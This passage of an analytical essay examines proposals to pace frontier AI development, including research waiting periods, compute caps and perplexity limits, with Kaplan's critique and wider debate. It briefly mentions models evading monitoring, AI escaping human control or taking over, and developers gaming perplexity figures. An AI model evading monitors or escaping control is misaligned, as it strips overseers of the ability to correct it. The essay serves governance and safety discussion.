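- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders with roughly an employee's access check that safety practices are adequate and work as described.
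- **A speed limit:** companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, so that AI does not come to build its successors without human involvement.
- **Pacing the frontier:** the law governs the speed of frontier development more broadly.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company can still test the model during that time, so evaluators could find a problem before the model starts influencing its successor.

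### What the evaluators can check

A promise to wait is easier to verify than a promise that a model is safe. An evaluator with access to the company's records could look for capability research that used the new model before day 15. Projects that improve both safety and capability are harder to judge, because the evaluator has to decide whether they count as capability research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of the company's internal risk teams. The evaluators would monitor the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well staff oversee its AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

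An outside assessor's access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least disclose the removals and which conclusions depended on the removed evidence. Compliance with a waiting period should be easier to report, because publishing the number of violations doesn't reveal research secrets.

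### How much each delay would slow a developer

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a much longer wait. Companies would use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, "perhaps 9 months". A six-month lag would be a milder version of the same rule.

Suppose a developer normally finishes a new generation of its model every 60 days. If research stopped during a 14-day wait, each generation would take 74 days. But the developer can keep working with its previous model, so the delay depends on how much worse that model is at research. The table shows the days per generation if research stops, if each generation makes research 50% faster than the last, and if each makes it 10% faster. The final column gives the margin needed for tests six months apart in the 50% case, assuming $G = 2$.

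| Wait | Research stops | 50% faster per generation | 10% faster per generation | Margin, 50% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 16 |
| 14 days | 74 | 65 | 61 | 14 |
| 60 days | 120 | 80 | 65 | 9.5 |
| 90 days | 150 | 90 | 68 | 8 |
| 6 months | 240 | 113 | 75 | 6 |
| 9 months | 330 | 135 | 82 | 5 |

These figures assume that the wait applies to every generation and that the developer always uses the newest model allowed. They also assume that research gets harder at the same rate as models get better at it, so every generation would take 60 days without a wait. The margins assume that each generation doubles the dangerous ability.

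That last assumption matters more than the length of the wait. If each generation quadrupled the ability, the developer would need a margin of about 45 with a 60-day wait, nearly three times what it would need with no wait if each generation only doubled it. A waiting period makes large gains arrive less often but doesn't limit the size of any one gain, so the developer would still need to forecast that size.

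More detailed models also find modest delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The simple calculation in the table gives 28 and 120 days over six generations in the 50% case, although the 50% is invented. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

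Lifland used the same family of models to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The ranges around these medians are wide. The estimates also assume that companies apply the wait to every incremental improvement starting in January 2027, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. If the rule covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could use a series of small updates immediately, because no single update would trigger the wait.

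A wait slows progress more when AI contributes more to research, as the difference between the 50% and 10% columns shows. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because the rule would have the most effect when progress is fastest and most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development should also find the rule easy to accept, since on their view it would slow progress very little.

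The same waiting period can still cover very different amounts of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, the company makes as much progress in 14 days as it once made in 28. A rule that sets the waiting period in days therefore needs someone with the authority to lengthen that period, as the agency in Amodei's proposal would have.

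A wait that applies only to a company's own research also doesn't cover everyone who can use the model. If the company sells a new model immediately, a rival could use it for AI research while its developer is still waiting. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Romeo Dean, 2026) therefore distinguishes rules for internal use from uniform rules that also cover outside users. It also considers a "freeze", under which nobody could do AI research with a model above a fixed level of capability. A freeze would stop AI's contribution from growing, but people could still find better methods.

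### Limiting the computing used for research

Lifland and Dean think a limit on computing is about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The limit would slow companies immediately, whereas a lag would matter more later, when AI does more of the research. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that letting companies use only 15% of their computing to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think even this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

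Such a limit requires detailed records. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen would have each company log the computing used by every job, who ran it, and what code or data it used. Software and staff would then sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as harmless, and an independent auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think the basic version could not withstand companies trying to evade a real slowdown, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

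The 15% limit applies to the share of a company's computing, so the amount allowed grows as the company's total computing grows. In their example, a company currently uses 64% of its computing to make models more capable. If it cut this to 15% but its total computing doubled every year, it would be using the original amount again in about two years. As with MIRI's limits on chips, more efficient methods could restore the original pace sooner.

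### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

OpenAI has suggested limiting the models themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Developers would agree not to exceed limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

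A week later, on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea part of a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Developers would bear the burden of proof only at those points. Between limits, a company could continue without showing that its model lacked any particular ability.

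Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and gives the next four words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each of the four words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For $n$ words with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the formula is

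$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}.$$

Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. In practice, they measure it on tokens instead of whole words, after pretraining and before later training stages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that it has improved alongside advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Loss also never saturates the way a test with a top mark does, although nobody knows how low it can go.

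### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

A limit on loss misses much of what makes current models capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

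A developer could also easily make the figure worse on purpose without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that can never write the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite if the test text contained a Z. A subtler version might give one token in 50 a probability of one in a million. This would raise a perplexity of 2 to about 2.6, even if the model predicted everything else as well as before. Auditors could probably catch crude tricks by reading the training code and briefly retraining the model to recover its hidden performance. But developers also have legitimate reasons to change how they train models or divide text into tokens, so it won't always be clear what counts as cheating.

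Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore slow capability growth somewhat while making each model harder to trust.

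Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring the finished model would correct the ranking of GPT-4.5 and o3, and evading monitors is at least a specific dangerous ability. But a developer can take these measurements only after most of the training is done. A limit based on them could keep the developer from using or releasing a model that exceeded it, but the model would already exist and somebody could steal it.

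### Why a general limit can miss a specific danger

Even an accurate measure of overall capability is an average, so a dangerous ability can grow a great deal without changing it much. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text comes from code for attacking computers, and a new model's perplexity on that code falls from 8 to 2. The model has become far better at predicting attack code, but its overall perplexity falls by only about 0.014%, which is too small a change to exceed any practical limit.

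A score that combines many benchmarks has the same weakness. Astra was much better than Sol at breaking software but no better at evasion, so a single number could not have described both changes. A limit on perplexity also doesn't reduce $G$, because elicitation can still improve.

Limits on overall capability are still useful if abilities usually grow together, because slowing them all will usually slow the dangerous ones. But a safety margin also has to cover the exceptions. A developer could use data from earlier models to estimate how far hacking or biology scores have risen for a given change in overall capability. It would then have to base the margin on the largest jump, with some allowance for a larger one, and keep testing the dangerous abilities directly.

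### Are small limits worth having?

Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's offer is hopelessly inadequate. In September, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the 50 to 85. If AI escapes human control after six more generations, waiting 14 days each time would delay the escape by 84 days. This figure is closer to a maximum than an estimate, because it assumes that nothing improves during the waits. In the table's 50% case, the delay is only 28 days.

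Häggström also criticizes Anthropic for refusing to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. He argues that a company that thinks it might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. The strength of this argument depends on how much a lone delay would reduce the total danger if rivals continued. But a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back much less than stopping would, particularly if older models are nearly as good at research, so the fear of falling behind is a weaker excuse for refusing the wait than for refusing to stop.

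In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the strategy behind the offer. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread through a "race to the top", since other companies compete for the same staff and customers. Mowshowitz considers the standard at the top "woefully inadequate" and points out that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He also thinks Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk very small. If Amodei is wrong about this, every company could copy Anthropic and still be unsafe.

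Downes (2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling them a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. The complaint is fair until OpenAI names a number, a milestone and somebody to judge whether a company has reached it. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would decide.

The case for starting anyway is that companies and governments don't yet know how to run a speed limit. The AI Futures Project argues that early pacing sets a precedent and builds practical knowledge, which would make stricter pacing easier later. A 14-day wait would force Anthropic to decide which projects count as capability research, how to keep a new model out of them, and what evaluators need to see. A 90-day wait would require the same decisions, and it is better to find the loopholes while little depends on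 the rule. Lifland likewise values the experiment partly as practice.

Larsen and colleagues apply this reasoning to perplexity. They think a limit would help even if it is incomplete and companies could game it, because regulators could tighten it after seeing how companies responded. They would also restrict research into better training methods, so that unused discoveries don't build up into an overhang.

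A weak rule could take the place of a strong one. A company could cite its 14-day wait as proof that it is pacing itself, and a legislature could write the same number into law and do nothing more. Anthropic could guard against this by publishing, before its next frontier model, which results would lead it to extend the wait and by how much.
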